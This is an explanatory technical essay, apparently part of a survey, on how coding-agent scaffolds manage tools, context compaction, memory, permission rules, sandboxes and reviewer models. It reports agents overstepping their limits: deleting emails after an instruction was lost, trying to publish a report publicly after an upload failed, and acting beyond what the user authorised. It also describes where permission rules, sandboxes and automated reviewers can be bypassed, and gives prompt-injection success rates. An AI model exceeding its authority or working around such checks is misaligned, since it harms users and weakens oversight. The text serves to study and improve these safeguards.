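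Another option is to let the model write a program that calls the tools. Anthropic notes that each ordinary tool call needs another run of the model, and that intermediate results accumulate in the context whether or not they are useful. A short program can loop over fifty files and return only the total. The model then doesn't receive the intermediate results, so it may miss an odd one that it would otherwise have caught.

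### Loading descriptions only when needed

Tool descriptions take up context even when the model never uses the tools. A version of Anthropic's text editor, for example, adds 700 tokens to the input. Several scaffolds therefore leave some descriptions out at the start and give the model a tool for finding them.

Claude Code loads a core set of tools and lets the model search for the rest by keyword or name. Codex does the same by default for tools from outside programs, and ranks the results by how well their words match the query. If the descriptions of outside tools would fill more than 10% of the context window, Hermes replaces them with three tools, one to search for a tool, one to describe it and one to call it.

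The disadvantage is that the model has to think to search for a tool. If it doesn't suspect that a tool for reading the company's calendar exists, it may tell the user that it can't check the date. A vague name or description can also keep the right tool out of the search results. The code shows that a tool is available, but not whether the model will find it.

### Tools and instructions from outside the scaffold

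Many of these extra tools are defined outside the scaffold's code. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a standard way for a separate program, called a server, to offer tools to a scaffold. Suppose a company runs a server for its bug tracker. When the scaffold connects, the server sends the names, descriptions and schemas of its tools, perhaps one to search for bugs and another to close them. The scaffold makes these available to the model like any other tool. If the model calls one, the scaffold passes the request to the server and returns the result to the model.

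A skill adds instructions instead of a new function. It is usually a folder containing a text file named `SKILL.md`, which might explain how a team prepares a software release. OpenCode initially shows the model only each skill's name and description, and the model calls a tool to load the full text. Claude Code also uses a single tool for all skills, so adding a skill doesn't lengthen the list of tools. The instructions may still lead the model to run commands it wouldn't otherwise have tried.

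Barbaste and colleagues found that nine of the eleven scaffolds they studied support skills and eight support MCP. Developers may not use these features as widely as scaffolds support them. Rombaut cites a 2026 survey of 2,926 code repositories, which found that developers rarely used advanced features such as skills.

Both mechanisms limit what anyone can learn from the scaffold's code. The code shows how the scaffold connects to servers and where it looks for skill files, but it doesn't contain the tool descriptions and instructions they supply. The operator of a remote server can change a tool's description or behavior without changing the scaffold. A reader would also need the list of connected servers, the text they currently send and the user's skill files to see what the model receives, and even then wouldn't have the code that runs on a remote server.

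### Models trained on particular tools

Developers don't write a schema for the text editor in the `primes.py` example. The schema is built into the model and they can't change it, so the request gives only a name and a dated type, such as `text_editor_20250728`. Anthropic says in *How tool use works* that it trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with its published tools, including this editor and a shell. As a result, it says, Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing, and recovers from errors better. The Claude 4 version of the editor has a new name and no longer has a command for undoing edits, so a developer who switches models may have to change the tool too.

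OpenAI takes the same approach with `apply_patch`. Developers supply no schema, because the model can already produce the format. In its advice on GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI describes updating the tools, including the code that applies these patches, as "a major lever" for performance. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI insider who wrote that Codex models are "trained in the presence of the harness". OpenCode adapts by giving GPT models a copy of the Codex patch tool in place of its usual editing tools.

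Built-in tools can also add instructions that the scaffold's author didn't write. In *Responses API Patches function*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer complains that the company adds its own instructions for `apply_patch`, including one not to apply patches by any other method. If so, the model may avoid a second editing tool that a developer offers, and the developer won't find the reason in the scaffold's code.

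The companies give no success rates to support their statements about reliability, but independent experiments support the general point. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models the same 2,748 tasks with different descriptions of the same tools. They renamed tools, merged or split them, rearranged their arguments, or spread one action over several calls. A program translated the calls back into the original actions and confirmed that every version could do the same things. Success rates still ranged from 0 to 97%, and a version that didn't change one model's success rate could reduce another's to zero. The success rates of two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, each varied by 32 percentage points.

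Splitting tools did little harm, but merging all the tools in a subject area into one, with an argument to select the operation, lowered the scores of the nine open-weight models by a median of 19 points. Some versions were awkward, such as one that required a separate call for each argument, so a developer choosing between sensible designs would probably see smaller differences. However, merging is an ordinary design decision, and someone could confirm from the code that the merged and separate tools permit exactly the same actions without learning that a particular model does much worse with one design.

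Training can make a model depend on the exact form of a tool. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), models trained on example calls tended to keep using a tool's old name after the researchers renamed it. Models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, sometimes used the new name.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, found a similar problem with simulated household tasks. They trained agents on thirteen tools, such as `Go` for walking to a drawer, then renamed the tools and grouped them into five. `Go` became one option within a tool called `ReceptacleControl`. Agents trained with one-line descriptions did well with the original tools but succeeded far less often with the grouped ones. Agents adapted better if their training had included fuller descriptions and a list of the valid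 tools at each step. However, the list came from the simulator, and most real environments can't supply one.

Liu and colleagues found that training a model on several versions of the tools restored its performance on those versions and on new combinations of the same changes, but not on new kinds of change.

Developers can instead adapt the tools to the model. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) describes a method that renames tools to be closer to what a small model already knows. The new names improved the models' performance without further training. Three people with programming experience compared the old and new names of 199 tools and, on average, found the new ones easier to understand. For instance, "Figlet" became "ascii_converter". A few names got worse, such as "ProductComparison", which became the vaguer "compare_options".

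## How the scaffold chooses what the model sees and remembers

Tool descriptions and results share the context window with everything else the model needs for its next step. The rule $c$ builds the window's text from the scaffold's records $s_t$ before every call. Ptacek's program copied its whole list each time. Larger scaffolds add text the user never typed, and in long sessions they later remove or rewrite some of it.

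### What one call contains

A typical context begins with the system prompt and the tool descriptions. Project instruction files and saved memory follow, then the user's request and the earlier steps, with the latest tool result at the end. The exact order varies. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* gives representative figures for a Claude Code session in which a user asks for a fix to a login bug:

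| Part of the context, in order | Tokens |
|---|---|
| System prompt | 4,200 |
| Notes that Claude saved in earlier sessions | 680 |
| Details of the computer and working folder | 280 |
| Names of tools from outside servers | 120 |
| One-line descriptions of skills | 450 |
| The user's personal instruction file | 320 |
| The project's instruction file | 1,800 |
| The user's request | 45 |
| The first four files Claude reads | 6,900 |

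The first seven items total 7,850 tokens, and none of them appears in the user's terminal. The request is less than 1% of what the model receives on the first call.

A project instruction file is plain text about how to work on a project, such as which command runs the tests. Claude Code looks for files named `CLAUDE.md`, while Codex and several others use `AGENTS.md`. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), Claude Code can load such files from the company, the user, the project and its subfolders. It joins them instead of letting one override another, so if two conflict, the model may follow either. It sends them as a user message after the system prompt. Anthropic describes them as "context rather than enforced configuration" and advises keeping each under 200 lines, because Claude follows longer files less reliably.

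The same project can give the same model different instructions in two scaffolds because their rules for loading instruction files differ. By default, Claude Code reads a project's `AGENTS.md` only if it finds no `CLAUDE.md` of any kind. A programmer who adds a private `CLAUDE.local.md` with one personal preference therefore switches off the team's shared instructions in `AGENTS.md` without any warning. Hermes uses the first instruction file it finds from a fixed list of names, and Barbaste and colleagues report that it blocks the entire file if the text matches a known pattern for hijacking a model.

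### Why the context can't keep growing

Because the model remembers nothing between calls, the scaffold has to resend the history every time. If the context starts at $s$ tokens and each step adds $d$, then $n$ calls send

$$ns + d\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

input tokens in total. With a 10,000-token start and 2,000 tokens per step, 50 calls send 50 × 10,000 + 2,000 × 1,225 = 2.95 million tokens. The last call contains only 108,000, so nearly all of the total is repetition. Doubling the run to 100 calls raises the total to 10.9 million, almost four times as much.

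Model providers reduce this cost with prompt caching, which skips some of the work when consecutive calls begin with identical text. The saving depends on keeping the early part of the context unchanged. Rombaut found that SWE-agent can delete old results in batches, because deleting one at every step would change the text each time and lose the saving. Hermes loads its saved notes once per session for the same reason. If the model adds a note during a session, Hermes writes it to disk but doesn't update the context.

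Caching lowers the price of the repeated text but doesn't shorten it. At the rate above, the 96th call would fill a 200,000-token window and leave no room for a reply. Long tasks take many more calls than that. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, had agents add a long series of dependent features to the same codebase. Runs in Claude Code averaged 770 to 1,891 turns, depending on the model. If each turn added 2,000 tokens, even 770 turns would produce a context of about 1.5 million tokens, more than the 1 million that Anthropic's newer models accept.

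Scaffolds therefore use compaction, which also saves money. If a scaffold replaces the first 50 steps of a 100-call run with a 5,000-token summary, the run sends about 6.3 million tokens instead of 10.9 million, including the call that writes the summary. These figures don't include any discount for caching.

Deng and colleagues report that, in the versions they tested in early 2026, Claude Code 2.1.50 compacted at about 80% of a 200,000-token window, or 160,000 tokens. Codex CLI 0.105.0 compacted at about 90% of a 272,000-token window, or 245,000 tokens. In the running example, Claude Code would compact at the 76th call and Codex at the 119th. Gemini CLI compacts at 50% of the model's limit, according to Barbaste and colleagues. With the 1-million-token window that Deng and colleagues gave it, that is about 500,000 tokens, which the running example would reach at the 246th call. Gemini CLI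 keeps the most recent 30% of the history word for word.

These thresholds change often. Anthropic now says that Claude Code's threshold depends on the model and the user's settings. Claude Code can also compact a conversation when the window is far from full. Soldani reports that, by default, it summarises a conversation of more than 200,000 tokens if the user leaves it for about an hour. A user who takes a break from a long session may therefore return to an agent with a much shorter record of the earlier work.

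### What each method loses

| Method | Example | What the model no longer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping old output | OpenCode can replace tool output older than the latest 40,000 tokens with markers | The exact text of early files and logs |
| Trimming by rule | Agentless drops the lowest-ranked files and reduces functions to their headings | Whatever the rule ranks low, even if this task needs it |
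| Model-written summary | Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI summarise the history | Anything the summarising model omits or gets wrong |
| Recoverable storage | Hermes keeps the full history in a searchable database | Anything the model doesn't think to search for |

Dropping old output leaves the user's messages in their original words. The agent can usually reread a file whose contents were dropped, but it can't recover the log of a crash that happened only once. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which the agent solved as many SWE-bench Verified tasks with placeholders for old output as with model-written summaries, and the placeholders cost less. The paper infers from this and similar results that rewriting the history loses more instructions than shortening it does.

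It is easy to predict from the code what a trimming rule will delete, but a badly chosen rule can be worse than a summary. If a scaffold keeps only the five latest turns, it deletes the opening message, where users often state their conditions. SWE-agent's rule avoids some of this loss by keeping the first tool results as well as the last.

Summarizing has become the usual method. Seven of the eleven scaffolds that Barbaste and colleagues studied write a summary when the context reaches a threshold. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the prompt with which Codex instructs the model to write a handoff to another model, including progress, key decisions, constraints, user preferences and next steps. Claude Code's summary includes the user's requests, important pieces of code, errors and their fixes, and unfinished tasks, but leaves out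 full tool results and the model's intermediate reasoning.

*Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out the main weakness of this method, which is that the summarising model has to judge what matters before anyone knows what later steps will require. Further compactions can lose more detail. OpenCode and Pi give the model the previous summary to update, so a detail missing from the first summary is unlikely to reappear in the third.

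Some scaffolds try to catch what a summary omits. Gemini CLI asks the model whether the summary is missing anything critical. Mistral Vibe puts the user's earlier messages back into the context next to the summary. Mistral Vibe's approach seems safer for instructions, because ordinary code copies them and keeping them doesn't depend on a model identifying them as important.

Some scaffolds store the full record of a session separately from the model's context, so that anything cut from the context can be recovered. OpenHands keeps every event in a permanent log and shortens only the view it sends to the model, so a person can replay the whole session later. Hermes ends the session at each compaction and starts a new one linked to the old one. It also gives the model a tool for searching past sessions. As with tool descriptions that load on demand, the model will search only if something in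 its context indicates that information is missing.

### A rule that applies to one folder

Claude Code lets a team write a rule that applies only to certain files. The rule loads when Claude reads, writes or edits a matching file, or views one with a simple shell command such as `cat`. For example, a rule for the folder `src/api` might forbid renaming the fields in a server's replies because an old mobile app depends on them.

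1. The user asks for a bug fix. Claude opens `src/api/auth.ts`, and Claude Code adds the rule to the conversation.
2. Later the context reaches its limit, and Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary. The summary describes the fix and omits the rule.
3. The user asks for a plan to rename `userId` to `accountId` throughout the project. Claude writes the plan without opening a file in `src/api`, and the plan includes the server's replies.
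4. The user approves. Claude opens a file in the folder to start editing, the rule loads again, and the model has a chance to notice the conflict.

If the user had asked before the compaction, the rule would have been in the context when Claude wrote the plan. The rule might not load in step 4 either if Claude renames everything with one `sed` command across the folder, because the shell commands that Soldani lists as triggers each view a single file.

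Soldani and Anthropic set out what happens to each kind of material when Claude Code compacts:

| Material | After compaction |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Present in full |
| Main `CLAUDE.md`, rules for the whole project, saved notes | Reloaded from disk |
| Rules for certain files, `CLAUDE.md` files in subfolders | Absent until Claude next touches a matching file |
| Skills already used | Reloaded, but long ones lose their endings and the oldest may disappear |
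| Files Claude has read or edited | Up to five return; any over 5,000 tokens return only as a file name |
| Instructions typed in the conversation | Only what the summary includes |

Anthropic therefore advises moving any rule that must survive compaction into the main `CLAUDE.md`, or removing its restriction to certain files. The rule then takes up room in every session, even those that don't involve the folder.

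### How often compaction drops instructions

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, reported that OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, had begun deleting her inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent running OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, and told it not to act until the user said so. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the scaffold summarised it, and the agent received a scripted user message to continue, which did not authorise any deletions.

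The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30. The summary lost the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) where the summary kept it.

This comparison is stronger evidence than the change from zero to 30, because the agent received the message to continue only after compaction. When the researchers repeated the original instruction in that message, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In the session that Wang and colleagues print, the summary had also changed the task to deleting promotional email and spam, which may help explain why repeating the instruction didn't always prevent deletions.

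They then tested compaction more widely by inserting 15 instructions into long records of chats, tool use and web research. On average, only 17% of the instructions survived across the methods they tested. Instructions about how to carry out the work survived least often. Calling an instruction important or placing it near the end helped somewhat, but the length of the context mattered more. In the records of tool use, up to about 90% of instructions survived when the context was only 10,000 tokens long.

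Most of the summarising models were small or open-weight, so the largest commercial models may do better. The one proprietary model, GPT-5.4-mini, kept between 6.7% and 98% of the instructions, depending on the setting. The inserted instructions were also somewhat artificial, but a similar problem appeared with 126 real constraints from bug reports, of which no method kept more than 28.6%.

A summary prompt that specifically asked for such instructions helped, but still kept fewer than 40% of them in the chats. A separate program preserved more than 90%. It had a small model read each user message, copy any lasting instructions to a list, and attach the list to the summary. On a test with two possible answers, the share of answers that followed the instruction rose from about 54%, barely better than guessing, to between 93 and 96%. Someone reading the scaffold could see whether it keeps such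 a list. If the scaffold only asks for constraints in the summary prompt, the reader could tell little about how many will survive.

Ordinary benchmarks may miss this kind of loss. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) argues that most of them set one fixed goal, include no further user messages, and let the agent reread its files. An agent that loses track of its progress can recover it from the files, but it can't recover a lost rule that existed only in the context. When the researchers gave agents three such rules, about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In records of real programming sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what not to do, six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

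### Memory between sessions

Compaction affects one session, but many scaffolds also save notes for later sessions. Barbaste and colleagues found that these scaffolds differ most in who writes the notes and who checks them.

In Claude Code, the model writes its own notes. By default, it saves the user's preferences and corrections, current projects, and where to find outside information. Each new session loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index, whichever is shorter, and the model can open the more detailed files when it needs them. Soldani points out that nobody reviews a note before Claude uses it. Claude Code deletes old session records after a set period but keeps the memory folder, so the notes don't expire.

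Codex builds its memory in the background. One model extracts notes from recent sessions, then a sub-agent without network access merges them into files. Codex ranks the notes by how often sessions use them and removes stale ones. Gemini CLI also searches finished sessions for useful material, but it puts its proposals in an inbox for the user to accept or reject, so a user who reads them carefully can catch a false note.

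Hermes limits its notes to two files of 2,200 and 1,375 characters, which keeps them short enough for a person to check. SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent save nothing for later sessions, which suits benchmarks that treat every task as separate. The notes that the other scaffolds save, like skill files, aren't part of the scaffold's code, so two people can run the same version with the same model and get different behaviour because their notes differ.

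### How a wrong note persists

Suppose an agent runs a project's tests while the database is down and saves the note "the database tests are broken, skip them". The next day the database is working again, but the scaffold loads the note and the agent skips the tests, so it never gets a result that would contradict the note. If a background process then draws lessons from that session, it finds another example of an agent skipping the tests and may write the same note again, even if somebody has deleted the first one.

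Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this cycle error reproduction. Their alternative stores what the agent did and the outcome, then generates new advice for each new task. It had a higher overall success rate on new tasks than the other memory designs they tested, and it used the fewest model calls on average.

*MemDoctor* (2026) measured how errors in an agent's memory affect its later answers. The researchers altered facts in the memory of an agent running Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, then continued the conversation. The altered facts raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points over a control edit. At the end of the conversation, 80% of them were still in memory, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record. When the researchers asked the model to find the fault without telling it that the answer was wrong, it found nothing in two-thirds of cases. When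 they did tell it, it mostly attributed the fault to the step that produced the answer, because the record appeared to support it.

A user who corrects a wrong answer may therefore leave its cause in place. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) found that fixing the memory prevented more of the later errors than fixing the affected part of the conversation. Fixing both prevented nearly all of them.

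Even accurate notes can deteriorate when a model keeps rewriting them. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), an agent whose memory was repeatedly rewritten scored 43.2. Adding new notes without rewriting the old ones raised the score to 50.0, and keeping the raw records of past attempts raised it to 76.6. Models grouped unrelated experiences and drew overly general lessons, and each rewrite started from the mistakes of the last. In the clearest case, the agent got worse at the problems its memory came from.

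Raw records, however, take up far more of the context than short lessons do, and keeping everything can make an agent less accurate when facts change. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test in which, once earlier facts had reversed, agents that only added to their memory did worse than agents with no memory. Removing the contradicted entries kept the agents accurate.

The same work describes saved notes that lose the limits on their use. For example, a stranger's email might suggest a new bank account for payments, and the agent might save the account number without recording that it came from a stranger. A later session could then treat it as the approved account. Notes lost such limits in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each note with its source's level of authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

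A note can also be correct and still lead to a mistake, as when an agent applies a preference for brief emails to a legal contract. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a program that searches for such failures by changing the user's question or the contents of memory and checking how the agent responds. The program found more confirmed failures than the other automated testing methods it was compared with, even when it could examine only the agent's final answers.

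## How permissions and sandboxes limit actions

In the email experiment described above, the agent's only restriction was an instruction, and compaction often removed it. A scaffold can also enforce limits in code. Suppose a user doesn't want an agent to push unfinished work to GitHub, a site that hosts code. The user could tell the model not to push, add a permission rule that makes the scaffold refuse `git push`, or run the agent's commands in a sandbox that blocks connections to GitHub.

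| Control | What applies it | What it guarantees | What the guarantee assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The model | Nothing, though it makes a push less likely | – |
| Permission rule | The scaffold, before a command runs | A matching command never starts | The scaffold recognises the command, and nobody removes or overrules the rule |
| Sandbox | The operating system, while a command runs | The command and any program it starts can't connect to GitHub | The command runs inside a working sandbox with the right settings |

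Anthropic points out that instructions in a prompt, like those in `CLAUDE.md` files, don't change what Claude Code allows. Soldani considers confusing such instructions with permissions the most common cause of losing control of an agent.

A permission rule for shell commands checks the command's text. It covers the form in which the model usually writes a command, and Anthropic warns that it "isn't a security boundary around the program". A sandbox applies however the model writes the command. But if the sandbox allows connections to GitHub for downloads, it can't distinguish a download from a push by the site's name alone. A rule can block `git push` while still allowing downloads, so the two controls work best together.

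Some rules also change the model's context. If a user denies an entire tool, Claude Code stops sending the tool's description to the model. If the user denies only certain uses, Claude Code still sends the description but blocks the matching calls.

### One command through the checks

Suppose the model sends Claude Code a request to run `npm install && npm test`, which downloads the packages a JavaScript project needs and then runs its tests. The user has allowed `npm test`, denied `git push`, chosen Manual mode, and turned on the sandbox while keeping the usual approval requests.

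1. **Rules.** Claude Code splits the line into two commands and checks the deny rules, then rules that require a request to the user, then the allow rules. Nothing matches the deny rule. The allow rule covers only `npm test`, and both commands need permission, so the rules don't settle the matter.
2. **Mode.** In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user about any command that its rules haven't settled, unless it recognises the command as read-only.
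3. **Approval.** The user sees the command and can approve it once, approve it and save a rule for next time, or refuse.
4. **Execution.** The command starts inside the sandbox. By default, it can write to the project folder and a temporary folder. When `npm` first tries to contact the server that holds the packages, Claude Code asks the user about that server.
5. **Result.** The output goes into the model's context. If the sandbox blocked the connection, Anthropic says, the result names the server, so the model can distinguish a blocked connection from a server that is down.

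If the model had added `&& git push`, the deny rule would have blocked the whole line, including the tests. Claude Code also asks the user about any command that it can't parse completely, because it doesn't assume that such a command only reads files.

The effect of permission rules depends on the order in which the scaffold checks them. Suppose a user allows all `git` commands but wants to be asked before `git push` runs. Claude Code asks before a push because it checks ask rules before allow rules. Docker's agent software checks allow rules first, so equivalent rules would let the push run without asking. Someone who has the rules but not the code that applies them can't tell which will happen.

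### Permission modes

A permission mode determines what the scaffold does with actions that no rule has settled. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six for Claude Code:

| Mode | What runs without asking the user | The `npm` line above |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading | Claude Code asks the user |
| `acceptEdits` | Reading, edits in the project and common file commands | Claude Code asks the user |
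| `plan` | Reading, and other commands that a second model approves | The second model decides, if available |
| `auto` | Reading, edits in the project and whatever a second model approves | The second model decides |
| `dontAsk` | Reading, and actions that the user has approved in advance | Claude Code refuses |
| `bypassPermissions` | Almost everything | Claude Code runs it |

Deny rules apply in all six of Claude Code's permission modes. Anthropic recommends using the `bypassPermissions` mode only inside a container or virtual machine, where the agent can't damage the user's own computer.

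The mode can also depend on how a session starts. According to Anthropic, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in `auto` but unattended runs in Manual. In an unattended run, Claude Code denies any action that needs approval because nobody is there to give it, unless the developer has supplied another way to approve it. A task that finishes in an interactive session can therefore be blocked by repeated denials in an unattended one, even with the same program, rules and model.

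### How frequent requests affect users

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are for harmless commands, so the high rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. Users reject plans much more often, turning down 39% of those Claude presents.

In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do programming work, and in each session replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed, and both missed 110. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

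The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also ran the study while considering whether to make automatic review the default. Even so, the difference is large, and the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue.

Many users respond to frequent permission requests by turning them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in `bypassPermissions`, and many users have saved rules that allow almost any command. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports a similar habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of staff had allowed every command beginning with `python`. A scaffold that requests approval for every action can therefore end up with less oversight than one that rarely requests it.

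A sandbox reduces the number of approval requests, because commands that stay inside it don't need approval. In a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 92.8% of Codex actions stayed inside the sandbox, and the rest would each have interrupted the user.

### A second model as reviewer

Codex can send those 720 requests to a separate agent instead. In the snapshot, this reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, Codex continued with a safer method, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The reviewer's 99% approval rate is even higher than that of Claude Code's users, so the rate is a poor measure of how well anyone is reviewing. Which actions a reviewer refuses matters more. On synthetic tests, OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of actions that went dangerously beyond the user's request and 99.3% of a set of actions prompted by hostile text.

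Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that can block Claude's actions. Routine reading and edits to project files skip the review. For everything else, a model makes a quick decision and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it blocks an action, it reconsiders the case with written reasoning. This second review reduced the share of actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4% in 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. It also let more dangerous actions through, raising the share missed from 6.6% to 17% in 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised.

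In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated a vague request as permission. A user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to a forced push, which can overwrite other people's work. Anthropic concludes that automatic review is a large improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but arguably worse for those who review every action carefully.

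The two companies give their reviewers different information. Claude Code's reviewer receives the user's messages and the tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. The agent therefore can't talk the reviewer into approving something, and hostile text on a web page doesn't reach the reviewer. However, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that name in a search or made it up. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that Codex's reviewer receives relevant tool results and can look up missing details, so it could check where the name came from, but any hostile text in those results reaches it too.

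An instruction is somewhat more effective in `auto` mode, because the reviewer also reads it. If the user has written "don't push", the reviewer blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow. It checks the conversation for the instruction each time, so this protection can also be lost if compaction removes the instruction. Anthropic recommends a deny rule when a block must be guaranteed.

Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested agents with and without these controls in 72 scenarios where outside content was designed to redirect the agent, with ten attempts at each. When GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex with full access, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 5.83% when the reviewer was on. For recent Claude models, the rate was 0.09% without the reviewer and zero with it. The controls helped GPT-5.6 Sol considerably, but the difference between the models was larger.

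### A refusal is also information

In the notation introduced earlier, a refusal is an observation $o_t$, so it can change what the model does next.

Ordinary errors also prompt a model to try another approach, sometimes with bad results. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer blocked the attempt, and Claude Code asked the user what to do. If Claude treated a refusal as a problem to work around, as it did the failed upload, it could take a second dangerous action.

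Both scaffolds therefore explain a refusal to the model and tell it how to proceed. Claude Code returns a reason, usually the name of the rule that the action broke, and tells the model to look for a safer method and respect the limit. Codex returns the reviewer's explanation and tells the model not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. The model may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise has to stop and ask. If the review times out, Codex doesn't run the action, but it tells the model that a timeout alone doesn't show that the action was unsafe. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the refusals.

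If a person refuses a request in Claude Code and types a comment, Claude receives the comment and continues working. If they only select "No" in the main conversation, Claude Code ends the turn.

These messages influence the model without controlling it, so the scaffolds also limit repeated refusals. Suppose a reviewer misses 17% of dangerous actions and its mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of three dangerous attempts gets through is

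$$1 - 0.83^3 \approx 0.43$$

In practice a reviewer probably judges similar attempts in similar ways, so the true figure may be lower, but the risk still grows with each attempt. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, an interactive Claude Code session goes back to asking the user. Codex interrupts the turn after three refusals in a row, or ten refusals in the last 50 reviews.

### From two limits to several layers

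Lecture slides from UT Austin reduce permission systems to two questions: what the agent can touch and when it has to ask for permission. Three of the scaffolds discussed so far handle these very differently. The Codex settings below date from mid-2026.

| | mini-SWE-agent | Codex CLI | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for commands | None | Yes | Yes |
| Sandbox by default | None | On, with no network access and with writing limited to the project and temporary folders | Off |
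| Default reviewer | Nobody | The user | A second model, in interactive sessions |
| The `npm` line above | Runs at once | Asks the user before using the network | The second model decides |

The step and cost limits that Barbaste and colleagues found in mini-SWE-agent limit how long a run lasts and how much the user pays, but they don't restrict which files the agent changes. The agent can delete a folder on its first step, at a cost of a fraction of a cent. Anyone who uses mini-SWE-agent on important files has to restrict its access separately, for example by running it in a container.

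OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* treats Codex's sandbox and approval policy as separate settings. With approvals set to `never`, Codex doesn't ask the user anything, but it still can't leave the sandbox. Full access removes both the sandbox and the approval requests. Even inside the project, Codex keeps certain folders read-only, including the one that holds its own settings. The cloud version first installs the project's software, with network access and any passwords it needs, then removes the passwords before the agent starts so that the agent can't leak them.

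By default, Claude Code relies on reviewing actions one at a time. Anthropic says its reviewer is not an isolation boundary and suggests adding one for unattended runs.

### What a rule outside the model guarantees

If a scaffold's code always blocks an action, the scaffold will not carry it out, however likely the model is to choose it. This remains true if the user switches to any other model, even a stronger one or one that ignores every instruction. It is one of the few facts about an agent's behaviour that a person, or sometimes a program, can establish from the scaffold and its settings alone.

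A reviewing model doesn't provide this guarantee, because its decisions depend on its weights. The scaffold's code shows which actions go to the reviewer and what happens if no decision comes back (in both Codex and Claude Code, the action doesn't run), but not which actions the reviewer will approve. OpenAI publishes the policy its reviewer follows, but a reader couldn't work out every decision from it.

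The guarantee also applies only to actions that pass through the check. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. Its built-in file tools follow permission rules instead, and tool servers on the user's computer run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. The University of Vermont warns its users that a control on one path doesn't automatically cover the other. To put everything behind one boundary, a user has to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a similar enclosure.

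If Claude Code's sandbox is turned on but can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. A separate setting makes the program exit instead, so someone checking an installation needs to look at both that setting and the one that turns the sandbox on.

Codex's reviewer has a similar limit, because it examines only requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues therefore say that it shouldn't count as protection against a model deliberately hiding its aims, and that other kinds of monitoring have to cover what happens inside the sandbox.

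Some harm is possible even when every action passes through a working check. An agent that can write to a project can damage it, and one with network access can leak anything it can read. A sandbox also doesn't keep files private from the company that runs the model, because the scaffold sends that company the text of every file the model reads.

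## How much the scaffold changes success rates and costs

The same scaffold can raise one model's success rate and lower another's, so its effect on success is harder to predict than the effect of a rule that blocks `git push`, which works the same way for every model. Zhang and colleagues argue that on tasks with many steps, and among models of similar ability, the choice of scaffold often changes an agent's score more than the choice of model. If they are right, a model's rank on a leaderboard that doesn't name scaffolds may be partly due to its scaffold.

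### Splitting the variation in scores

Testing this claim takes a grid in which several models each run in several scaffolds. Suppose two models get these scores:

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Model B | 66 | 64 | 65 |
| Average | 63 | 67 | 65 |

The variance is the average squared distance from the overall mean of 65, which is (25 + 25 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 13. It splits exactly into three parts:

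$$\text{total} = \text{model} + \text{scaffold} + \text{interaction}$$

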